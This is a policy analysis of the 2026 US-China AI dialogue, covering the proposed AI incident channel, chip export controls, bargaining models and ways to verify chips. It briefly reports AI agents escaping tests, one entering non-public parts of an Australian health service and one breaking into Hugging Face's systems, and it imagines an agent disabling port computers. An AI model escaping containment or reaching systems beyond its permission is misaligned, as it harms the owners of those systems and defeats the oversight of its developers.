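The first exchange came on 20 September, about eighteen weeks after the Beijing summit, when Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He described this as a way to communicate, well short of a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, the issue China has most consistently wanted to reopen.

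Li called the talks "not bad". The Chinese account did not mention Bessent's proposal. Four days later, MOFCOM said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Perhaps the ministry meant the first under Trump, since the Geneva meeting was also officially called the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

### The texts of September 2026

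China accepted the proposal within the week. The White House published its account of Xi's state visit on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American passage on AI. The Chinese passage is the seventh of eight points in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026).

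| Element | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
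| Incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a channel for "AI incidents" |

An exchange in October would have met the terms of the American text but not the Chinese one. Both governments refer to the "next" exchange, so both evidently count New York as an earlier one.

The difference in terminology could cause more trouble. According to the White House, both presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Under that definition, the American text would not cover incidents involving today's chatbots and agents. The Trump administration clearly means all AI, so the mismatch is harmless for now, but a later administration might interpret the American text differently.

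The omissions from both texts are more important. Neither covers non-state actors, which were Bessent's stated reason for the talks in May, or testing models and keeping them under human control. During the visit Xi did call for the two sides to "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Trump wrote on the morning of the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, warned afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An agreement to exchange views was probably the most that both presidents could sign.

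The Chinese document separately announces that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, so the AI incident channel seems to be civilian. An incident in which a naval drone behaves unexpectedly in the South China Sea could fall under either arrangement, and officials would have to decide in advance which line to use.

### What an incident channel would need

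The United States and China already have two crisis lines, a hotline between the capitals from 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between the militaries from 2008. Their record is poor. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. In February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the military line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* by the former American diplomat Kimmel.

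The military line has worked at least once. In 2020 American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the line to reassure them. An expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) says that China usually prefers private, direct contact when it is worried about escalation. Together, these cases suggest that Chinese leaders answer when they fear a war and stay silent when they want to show anger. An AI accident that damaged something in China could easily provoke both fear and anger.

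Proposals for an AI hotline mostly borrow from the Cold War. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) uses the US-Soviet hotline of 1963 and a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents as models. The 1971 agreement is the more useful precedent because it settled in advance what the two governments should tell each other, including warnings of planned missile launches. Ruhl suggests that an AI version could also cover very large training runs and new military systems that use AI, which goes well beyond anything in the September texts.

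Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and starts disabling computers at Chinese ports. Before the US government can warn China, the company has to notice, work out that its own system is responsible and tell the government. Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, concede that neither country has a mature system for such reports. Either government could therefore learn of an accident too late to give early warning, or hear of it first from the other side.

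Elmgren and Koh would have the State Department handle the American side of the channel, because it already runs the American end of a nuclear notification centre. It would get technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. Their preferred counterparts are the Chinese Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. They want civilians to host the channel because military contacts tend to be the first disrupted by political disputes. The actual arrangement, however, began under Bessent, whose Treasury staff is small and has not traditionally handled AI. CAISI has the expertise, but its agreements with the companies are voluntary and it cannot stop a model's release. The Asia Society sees the same problem in China, where several agencies have a claim to judging the risks of frontier models but none is clearly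 in charge.

The caller also needs to know whether the event qualifies. Bessent's standard is an incident serious enough to concern national security, which each government would judge for itself. Elmgren and Koh propose a narrower definition: a sudden event in which an AI system fails, is hacked, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response.

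Two incidents from 2026 show how much that threshold would exclude. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though OpenAI found no sign that it had opened any patient's records. In another case, an OpenAI agent escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, whose staff fought it off with the help of a Chinese model. Neither incident would clearly qualify, because neither needed a large-scale emergency response, but a foreign government would want to hear about both. A lower threshold would bring in many minor reports, while a higher one might leave the line unused for months, so its staff would have no practice when a real emergency came. Elmgren and Koh propose reserving alerts for emergencies and keeping the line in use with routine exchanges.

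The Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. An AI agent that copies itself from one computer to the next can do most of its damage in that time, and Ruhl imagines cases in which the two governments have only minutes. But in the first minutes nobody knows much, and a wrong report could also do harm. The first message should probably be very short, saying only that the system is American, that nobody ordered the attack, and how to block it. Details can follow later.

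The hardest question is what information to withhold. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts, excluding intelligence, blame, policy arguments and attacks that one government clearly attributes to the other. This last exclusion is hard to apply, because the Chinese official who answers the phone wants to know whether the event is an accident or an attack. The American caller has reasons to be vague, since a full explanation might reveal how a company's model works or describe an unrepaired software flaw. A dishonest government could also use the line to pass off an attack as an accident. The receiver will therefore mainly trust the parts of a message it can check, such as the addresses of the computers the agent is using.

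After a hotline call, both sides need to know what they are expected to do. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Christopher LaRoche warns that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose supporting the hotline with a standing body, modelled on the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea. It would agree definitions, share information routinely, write the notification procedure and review each incident afterwards. The reviews might be the most valuable part, because a government that has seen an earlier warning proved right has a reason to believe the next one.

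### What experts can prepare

Much of this thinking comes from Track 2 dialogues. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have convened experts on AI and national security since 2019, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits these meetings with helping to lay the groundwork for Geneva. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counts twelve such dialogues between China and the West. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that three American researchers travelled to China shortly before the Beijing summit to discuss how humans might lose control of AI, and came home convinced that there was a basis for structured talks. Experts can try out definitions and find out what the other side would reject with little political risk, but they can't order a ministry to answer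 the phone and don't know what their governments know about real incidents. Xiao adds that direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become harder, and that some worry that attending a meeting could make later travel difficult.

### What each side wants, and whether talk is enough

Bessent has given the fullest list of American aims. In a speech on 10 November, reported by The Straits Times, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and keep "human judgment firmly in command". Earlier, after the New York talks, he stressed transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. The American side wants early warning and more information about Chinese AI, but no limits on its own companies, because Trump believes they are ahead.

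The Chinese government has been vaguer in public about the dialogue, but its domestic policy gives some idea of its concerns. Xi has spoken repeatedly of early warning and emergency response for AI, and a 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. China also wants to be treated as an equal. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes that China could exchange test methods and incident reports reciprocally, but would not accept being "folded passively" into a risk assessment system that the United States alone had defined. She also wants developing countries to have a say, which fits the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July with 29 countries.

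Chinese institutions would like access to the strongest American models so that they can find weaknesses in their own networks before attackers do. Anthropic shared Mythos with about 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander consider such access too sensitive in Washington even to put on the agenda. The United States can therefore use the channel to warn China about an attack by such a model, but not to provide the best means of defence.

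*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 policy documents from American and Chinese governments and companies, in the original languages, and found areas of strong and moderate overlap in how the two countries see the risks of AI and how they would govern it. But similar wording can reflect different aims. Kimmel notes that when Xi asks for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may be thinking of protecting China's technology from foreigners as much as of protecting users.

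The dialogue may produce only talk. Kimmel, who supports it, sets out this objection well. Both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as adding an agreement to a thin summit, looking responsible or delaying binding rules. Their record is also discouraging. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. The agreement was short-lived, and nobody could enforce it because it depended on intentions that neither side trusted the other to judge.

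Kimmel also asked two small groups to rate twelve possible topics for the talks. Seven former American officials who had negotiated with China thought only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software, had a better than even chance of progress. Six people from Track 2 and AI safety work were more hopeful about almost every topic. Thirteen people, mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, are weak evidence, but the gap is believable because the former officials had watched earlier dialogues collapse over unrelated quarrels.

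MacCarthy and Schonander answer that the dialogue should not be judged by whether it produces commitments. They want the two governments to share what they know about a few technical dangers, and each to act on it for its own reasons, as they did with nuclear weapons in Lima. This works when a precaution is worth taking regardless of what the other side does. An American company that learns how to stop its agents from escaping will do so whether or not Chinese companies follow. It works less well when a precaution costs money or slows a company down against its competitors, such as delaying a model for months of testing, because each side will then want to see the other delay too. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some constraints on AI development in both countries, but the September texts contain no step toward such agreements.

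The objection is much weaker against the incident channel. A warning can help even without any promises, provided the other side believes it. Progress is also fairly easy to judge, because a working channel needs a named office in each capital, a written threshold and regular test messages. As of mid-November, neither government had announced any of these.

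## Why the two agendas are different kinds of bargain

If the United States lets Chinese companies buy more Nvidia chips, China gains computing power and the American lead shrinks, so most of what one government gains, the other loses. But if one government warns the other about an AI accident, both benefit, because the warning limits the damage and makes the other government less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. Both also benefit from keeping terrorists from getting models that could be used equally well against either country.

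Chips are not a pure contest, though, because American companies earn money from the sales and Americans disagree about how much the controls hold China back. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings analysis arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers have to learn to do more with less computing power. If that is right, relaxing the controls would harm the United States less than it seems.

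The AI channel also involves conflict. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that there are always many possible versions of a treaty, so governments must bargain over which one to adopt before they turn to enforcing it. The longer they expect the treaty to last, the more reason they have to bargain hard over its terms. Washington and Beijing can both want an incident channel and still disagree about who has to reveal more. American companies run most of the strongest agents, so a rule that requires reporting every serious failure would probably produce more American reports than Chinese ones.

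| | Chip channel | AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | How much computing power each country has, plus company revenue and supplies of rare earths | Accidents, misuse by third parties, and the risk of mistaking an accident for an attack |
| Who can act alone | Either government can stop a sale, but a sale needs both | Either government can make its own systems safer, but a warning needs a sender and a receiver |
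| How fast a promise can be reversed | Within days for a licence rule; chips already delivered stay delivered | At once, by not calling or not answering; facts already shared stay shared |
| How a breach would be seen | Easily for a new rule or a blocked shipment; with difficulty for smuggling or false statements by buyers | With difficulty, because silence can also mean that nothing has happened |
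| Who at home pays | American chip makers, Chinese AI companies, and exporters and users of rare earths | Almost nobody for an incident line; AI developers if a deal requires tests or limits |

A serious obstacle to trading chips for safety commitments is that China could take back what it gave more easily than the United States could. Chips work for years after delivery, while China could stop reporting incidents the day after the last shipment. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* describes the general problem that when two parties deliver one after the other, whoever goes first has to trust the other and risks exploitation. The United States could reduce its risk by licensing chips in small batches, but China would then face the same problem, since the United States could cancel the next batch after China had made costly changes to its AI industry.

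A treaty can also slow withdrawal by requiring notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends four months' notice for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, members might still be bound by the cap when the outsider was ready to train.

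Breaches are hardest to see when an agreement limits what companies develop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that agree to slow down but have more advanced systems internally than the ones they release, so rivals see a new capability only after a delay. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more tempting.

How hard people will fight for each channel depends partly on the burden it creates at home. Chip rules do serious harm to a few companies, and those companies lobby. An incident line takes up some staff time in a few offices, so hardly anyone has a reason to oppose it. But no industry would lobby to save it either, which makes it easy to sacrifice in a dispute about something else.

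### When linking issues makes a deal, and when it breaks one

The theory of issue linkage dates mostly from around 1980, when scholars of international relations were trying to explain why governments kept tying unrelated subjects together. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known cases looked like exercises of power, in which a country used a strong position on one subject to extract concessions on another. They added a second motive from the economics of exchange. Two governments may each want something that the other can give up with little loss. If one agreement mainly benefits the first country and another mainly benefits the second, the two countries may accept both agreements together even if neither would pass alone. Linkage then replaces a cash payment, which governments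 are usually reluctant to make to each other.

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Its central idea is the zone of possible agreement, the set of terms that every party prefers to having no deal. Adding an issue can create or enlarge this zone. It can also shrink or destroy the zone, if a party would lose more on the new issue than it would gain on the old one, or merely shift gains to the stronger side. Removing an issue can have any of these effects too. Sebenius also warns that larger packages require more information, involve more ministries, and may combine issues that affect each other in ways nobody foresaw.

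*Why Collaborate?* (Haas 1980) focuses on how officials come to see two subjects as connected. It calls a link tactical if only the bargain connects the subjects, and substantive if shared knowledge connects them. If China refused to report AI incidents until it got better chips, the link would be tactical. If officials in both countries concluded that they could not check a limit on AI development without counting chips, the link would be substantive, and separate talks would make little sense even if both governments wanted them. Because knowledge changes, a tactical link can become substantive.

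Some evidence on how linkage works in practice exists, but it comes from climate talks among nearly 200 countries. Jepsen's *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed* describes a dispute between optimists, who expect linkage to produce package deals, and pessimists, who expect governments to withhold information and hold the whole negotiation hostage over one issue. In a Danish study of the same talks, *Fra konflikt til kompromis* (2011), Jepsen found that linkage had contributed to agreements on technology, forests, adaptation and finance, but less to an agreement on cutting emissions, the issue with the highest economic stakes. If the same pattern holds between Washington and Beijing, adding chips to the AI talks would be unlikely to settle the chip dispute.

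### Three cases with numbers

An example shows how the same tactic can produce opposite results. In each pair of numbers, the first is the United States' gain or loss compared with having no deal, and the second is China's. Each government signs any deal that gives it a gain. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

In the first case, a safety deal is worth +3 to the United States and +2 to China, and an easing of chip controls is worth -5 to the United States and +6 to China. If officials negotiate the two separately, both governments sign the safety deal and the United States refuses to ease the controls. If China insists on a package of both, the United States refuses it, because the package is worth -2 to the United States and +8 to China, and both countries lose the safety deal. This leaves China 2 points worse off than separate negotiations would.

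The package in this case creates more total value than the safety deal alone, 6 points against 5. If the points were money, China could pay the United States between 5 and 6 points and leave both countries at least as well off as with the safety deal alone. The compensation could take the form of concessions on an easier subject. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, considers farm trade relatively simple to advance compared with AI and chip controls. But soybean purchases can't easily make up for a loss of military or technological advantage, so China may have no way to compensate the United States.

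The second case keeps the safety deal at (+3, +2) but makes the chip concession less harmful to the United States, at (-2, +6). The concession might involve an older chip, or American officials might have decided that the controls do little good. The package is now worth (+1, +8). If the only alternative is no deal, the United States signs, but it gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would have gotten from the safety deal alone. China gains 6 points by linking the two. Tollison and Willett saw this use of power in most of the famous cases. It works only if the Americans believe that China would give up a safety deal that benefits China too.

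In the third case, the safety deal alone is worth (+3, -1), and the chip concession is again worth (-2, +6). China refuses the first and the United States refuses the second, so separate talks produce nothing. The package is worth (+1, +5), so both countries sign. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement of this kind, in which countries that verifiably follow certain safety and security practices may buy large numbers of advanced chips.

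Which case applies depends on the safety deal. An incident hotline probably belongs in the first or second, because both governments want early warning. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would look more like the third, because it would mainly restrict Chinese companies and Beijing would want something in return.

### Relative gains

The analysis so far assumes that each government cares only about its own gains. Realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for power, doubt this. A government may turn down a deal that benefits it if its rival would benefit more, because the rival could later use that advantage against it.

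*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula for two competing economies, in which each one's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. If only one country slows down for safety, it becomes less secure, so both cut safety work to the minimum. This argument applies only to a country slowing down alone. If both slow down by the same amount, neither falls behind, which is the reason to negotiate.

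To apply the same idea to the worked example, suppose each government subtracts a fraction k of the other's gain from its own. The safety deal of (+3, +2) is then worth 3 - 2k to the United States and 2 - 3k to China. Both sign if k is below two thirds. Above that, China refuses because the United States gains more, even though the deal would make China safer. At k = 1, each point one side gains cancels a point for the other, so no agreement on any subject can have a positive value for both.

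Packages that include chips fail at much lower values of k. In the second case, the package of (+1, +8) is worth 1 - 8k to the United States, which refuses once k exceeds one eighth. The package in the third case fails once k exceeds one fifth. Even a mild concern about relative position therefore rules out the packages but not the stand-alone safety deal, which is a strong reason to keep chips out of that deal.

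A disaster that hits both countries also remains worth preventing. If each would lose 10 points, preventing it is worth 10 × (1 - k) to each. This benefit shrinks as rivalry (k) grows, but stays positive while k is below 1.

Critics of the realist argument say that k, the weight a government gives to relative gains, isn't fixed. It should be high only where a lead can turn into coercion or war. By this reasoning, American officials can worry a great deal about relative gains from chips and very little about relative gains from a telephone line. The number of countries also matters, because in a world of many equals, a government that worries too much about one partner misses out on gains compared with all the others. This second point gives less reason for optimism here, since the United States and China have few rivals at the frontier of AI apart from each other.

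*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) objects to the distinction between absolute and relative gains. It argues that when two countries divide something, the division is always relative, and any goodwill or profit that follows is a separate dividend. In its example, the 1993 border agreement between China and India, India accepted the existing line, which China had largely imposed in 1962, and so got less than it wanted, whatever the later benefits of calm. Separating division from dividend is useful here because deciding how many advanced chips China may have is almost entirely a matter of division. A working incident line mostly produces a dividend, although the two governments still have to divide the burden of reporting.

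### When the gap changes what a safety deal is worth

The example also assumed that the value of chips and the value of safety can be added together. This is reasonable for an incident line, which doesn't slow either country's AI development. The assumption fails for an agreement to limit or pause the development of frontier models, because such an agreement tends to freeze the two countries in their current positions. Its value to each government therefore depends on the gap between the two countries, which chips affect.

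Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that the incentives to sign may depend closely on this gap. The expected future gap also matters. Suppose that China is seven months behind and expects the gap to shrink to three months in a year and then stay there. Suppose also that, over the next five years, the reduced danger from a pause is worth 2 points a year to China, and that China loses half a point a year for each month it lags.

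If China signs today, it gains 2 points a year for safety and loses 3.5 for its position, for a total of -7.5 over five years. If it waits a year, its lag averages five months during that year, and it loses 2.5 points. It then signs at a lag of three months and gains half a point in each of the remaining four years, for a total of -0.5. If it never signs, its total is -8.5. Signing today is therefore better for China than never signing, but waiting a year is much better than either.

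But if chip controls keep the lag at seven months, waiting a year yields -9.5, and China does better by signing at once. On this logic, tight controls could persuade China to negotiate, while the prospect of more chips would give it a reason to delay. An American president who expects the US lead to grow will also want to freeze it later, or not at all. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. A pause is hardest to agree on when each government expects its position to improve with time. It is easiest when both expect the gap to stay roughly the same or when both are badly frightened.

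The size of the gap also affects whether a pause would last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its lag. At first the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's methods, but this source runs out as the gap closes. The leader has those 12 months to discover that the follower is cheating and resume work.

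Each country gets 2.5 points if both respect a pause and 1.0 if they race openly. A country that secretly breaks the pause gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, and the other gets 0.6. If the cheating country is caught in time, it gets 1.0, as in an open race. Inspectors therefore need only about a 32 per cent chance of catching cheating in time to make it unattractive, because a 68 per cent chance of 3.2 and a 32 per cent chance of 1.0 average 2.5, the same as respecting the pause.

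Policing a pause gets harder the longer it lasts. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The time the trailing country would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although the visible gap between the countries' models hasn't changed. Inspections cost more as the time to find a violation shrinks, and after nearly 19 months they cost more than either country gains from the pause.

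Gan models hardware restrictions as slowing the follower. With as much computing power as the leader, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause could not begin unless monitoring became cheaper. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and cutting its own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Halving the flow of methods from the leader raises it to 14.9 months, so in this model protecting algorithms gives the leader more time than these hardware restrictions do.

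Chip controls could also work against an agreement. In Gan's model, if the leader expects to win 55 per cent of the control over AI in an open race, instead of half, the follower gains less from the pause and has more reason to cheat, and cooperation lasts about 11 months instead of 19. Controls that widen the American lead might therefore give the United States more time to respond but China less reason to comply. Gan varies these effects separately, so the model doesn't show which would be larger. Because Gan also chose the payoffs, the direction of each effect is more informative than the number of months.

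A very large gap might produce a different kind of deal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and an AI system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then sign an agreement that mainly lets China check that American development is moving slowly, since China has too little computing power to need much monitoring. China might get older models or a share of the economic benefits in return. The chip and AI channels would then no longer be separate, because the distribution of computing power would determine who had to submit to inspection.

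How much a government fears losing also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers governments choosing between a complete pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and weighs the winner's advantage against a disaster that would harm everyone. Self-interest can favour the pause fairly easily if the loser merely earns less money, but if the loser faces domination by the winner, the disaster has to look much worse before a pause makes sense. Chinese leaders who see export controls as an attempt to keep their country permanently behind will probably see losing as closer to domination.

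### When separation can last

Judging by the numbers, an AI channel can probably stay separate as long as it deals with agreements that both governments want in their own right and that don't change the gap in capability. An incident line meets both conditions. So does an exchange of methods for testing models, provided the methods don't help anyone build stronger ones. A pause meets neither condition if China expects to catch up. Separation therefore protects modest agreements but leaves out ambitious ones that require concessions on other issues.

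*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a useful way to judge an agreement's stability, by how much the first country to leave would improve its chances of winning the race. Leaving a pause could improve them a lot, but abandoning an incident line would not improve them at all, so neither government has a technological reason to abandon one.

China might still have a bargaining reason to link the two agendas. In the second case above, it gains 6 points if it can get the United States to concede on chips in exchange for the safety deal. The United States has to guess whether China would really reject the safety deal otherwise. If it concedes, it gets 1 point for certain. If it refuses, it keeps 3 points when China is bluffing and gets nothing when China isn't. It should therefore concede only if it thinks the chance that China will carry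 out the threat is above two thirds. That threshold is hard to meet, because China would lose 2 points by carrying out the threat. But governments that bargain repeatedly sometimes accept a loss to be believed the next time, and China's use of rare earths in 2025 has made its threats more credible.

In the first case, China has nothing to gain from a threat, because the United States would rather lose the safety deal than make concessions on chips. Separation is therefore safest when American officials consider such concessions unacceptable. The more relaxed they become about selling chips, the more tempted China will be to ask for some in return for cooperation on safety. American enthusiasm for the AI channel has a similar effect, since China can infer from it how much the United States might concede to keep the channel.

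Neither government knows the other's numbers, so if they lose a good safety deal, it will most likely be by mistake. Chinese officials might believe they are in the second case, demand chips, and then discover they are in the first. The United States could make the same error by threatening new chip restrictions to get a safety commitment that China finds too burdensome. Having Bessent and He run both sets of talks makes such threats easier to deliver, but it also makes mistakes easier to correct, because each man can see what the other would lose on both subjects.

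A channel can also collapse without either government planning it, as when one imposes a chip rule for its own reasons and the other cancels a meeting on AI because carrying on would look weak. China currently has a reason to avoid such cancellations, but that reason depends on Trump being president and on how Beijing sees him. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says that officials in Beijing blame the latest American restrictions on divisions within the administration, which gives them an incentive to protect their relationship with Trump himself (China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026)).

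Making the AI channel more valuable to whoever might threaten it is the best protection against both kinds of collapse. If the incident line were worth 5 points to China instead of 2, China would lose more by abandoning it, so a threat to do so would be less credible. The line would be worth more once it had delivered a few useful warnings.

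## How the technology ties the two agendas together

American and Chinese officials can agree to leave chips out of their AI talks. But if those talks produce a limit on developing powerful AI, each government will want to check that the other is complying, and the most practical way to do that is to count and inspect chips.

An AI model is a set of files, which anyone can copy or hide. The chips that train it fill a large building, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. This makes them practical for inspectors to count, and it is also why the United States could restrict them. Inspectors checking an AI agreement would want to know who has advanced chips, where they are and what they are being used for, just as export control officers at BIS do.

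### Declaring and counting chips

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations. By the earlier estimate, 30,000 H200s could reach that limit in just over three months. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, inspectors would have to confirm that declared chips are doing what their owners claim, and to rule out undeclared training in both known and hidden data centres.

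The governments would begin by exchanging lists of their large data centres, which they could do today. A site with 30,000 H200s would be hard to leave off the list unnoticed. An eight-chip server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the site needs nearly 40 megawatts before cooling, and analysts can look for its power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images. Ten sites with 3,000 chips each would be much easier to pass off as ordinary data centres. To find undeclared sites like these, Baker and colleagues would rely partly on intelligence agencies, interviews with staff and whistleblower programmes. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a hidden site and how loyal they are.

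Counting the chips at each site is also technically feasible. Manufacturers give chips serial numbers, and BIS learns from export filings how many went to each buyer, but not how many the buyer still has. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore recommends a central registry of chips and their owners. Inspectors could then check a small sample. If an operator had secretly moved 1 per cent of its chips elsewhere, checking 300 randomly chosen serial numbers would reveal at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time, even if the operator had a million chips.

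Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within a day or two. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults, so removing a few more would hardly disrupt a data centre. China is unlikely to send chips to the American embassy in Beijing, but under an AI agreement a laboratory in a neutral country could receive them instead.

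A sample can reveal that declared chips have left their site, but it can't reveal chips that nobody declared. A complete Chinese list would also be awkward for Beijing. It would have to include any smuggled chips, which would give BIS evidence against the suppliers. It would also show how many processors Huawei has produced, and so how well American controls on chipmaking machines are working. Information that China disclosed in the AI channel could therefore hurt it in the chip channel. The United States could promise not to use the list for enforcement, but some members of Congress already object to letting Chinese companies keep chips they got through loopholes, and would probably object to an amnesty too.

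### Working out where a chip is

Engineers can estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so they cover at most about 2,000 km in a 10-millisecond round trip, and the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the landmark. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how an inspector can narrow down the chip's location by combining measurements from several landmarks.

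A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore landmark through fibre. If that landmark accepted only replies within 10 milliseconds, it could approve chips in Singapore and nearby Malaysia and reject any in Shenzhen. The margin is much smaller close to China. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, or 1.5 milliseconds round trip, and winding cables and network equipment can easily add more delay than that. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want many landmarks near places with a high risk of smuggling.

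The 200 km figure also applies only to fibre. Signals travel through air or space at about 300 km per millisecond, so the strict limit for a 10-millisecond reply is 1,500 km, which is still too short to reach the Chinese mainland from Singapore. A more serious weakness is that the method locates only the key. If someone extracts the key from a chip, another device can answer in the chip's place. Someone could also tamper with the landmark. And a chip has to be installed and connected before it can reply, so the method couldn't locate any H200s in Hong Kong that are still in their boxes.

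Location checks are nevertheless close to practical use. Engineers have tried a simple version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which it reportedly plans to introduce on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen are more cautious in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They also prefer this method to the alternatives, and would add physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, but they think its supporters have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. They expect it to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. That would be useful for export controls but well short of what a treaty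 between rivals would need.

### Finding out what the chips did

A chip that stays in its declared data centre can still take part in a forbidden training run. Inspectors would have to find out what the chip did there, and much of the technology for that is still at the research stage.

Companies use the same chips to train models and to run them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a government could split a large training run between several data centres or make training look like inference. A training run is also harder to detect among a large amount of legitimate work. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 27 per cent of a year's computing time on 30,000 H200s, which would leave a noticeable gap in the records. On 300,000, it would take less than 3 per cent, so inspectors would have to account for more than 97 per cent of the chips' work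 to be sure that the run hadn't happened.

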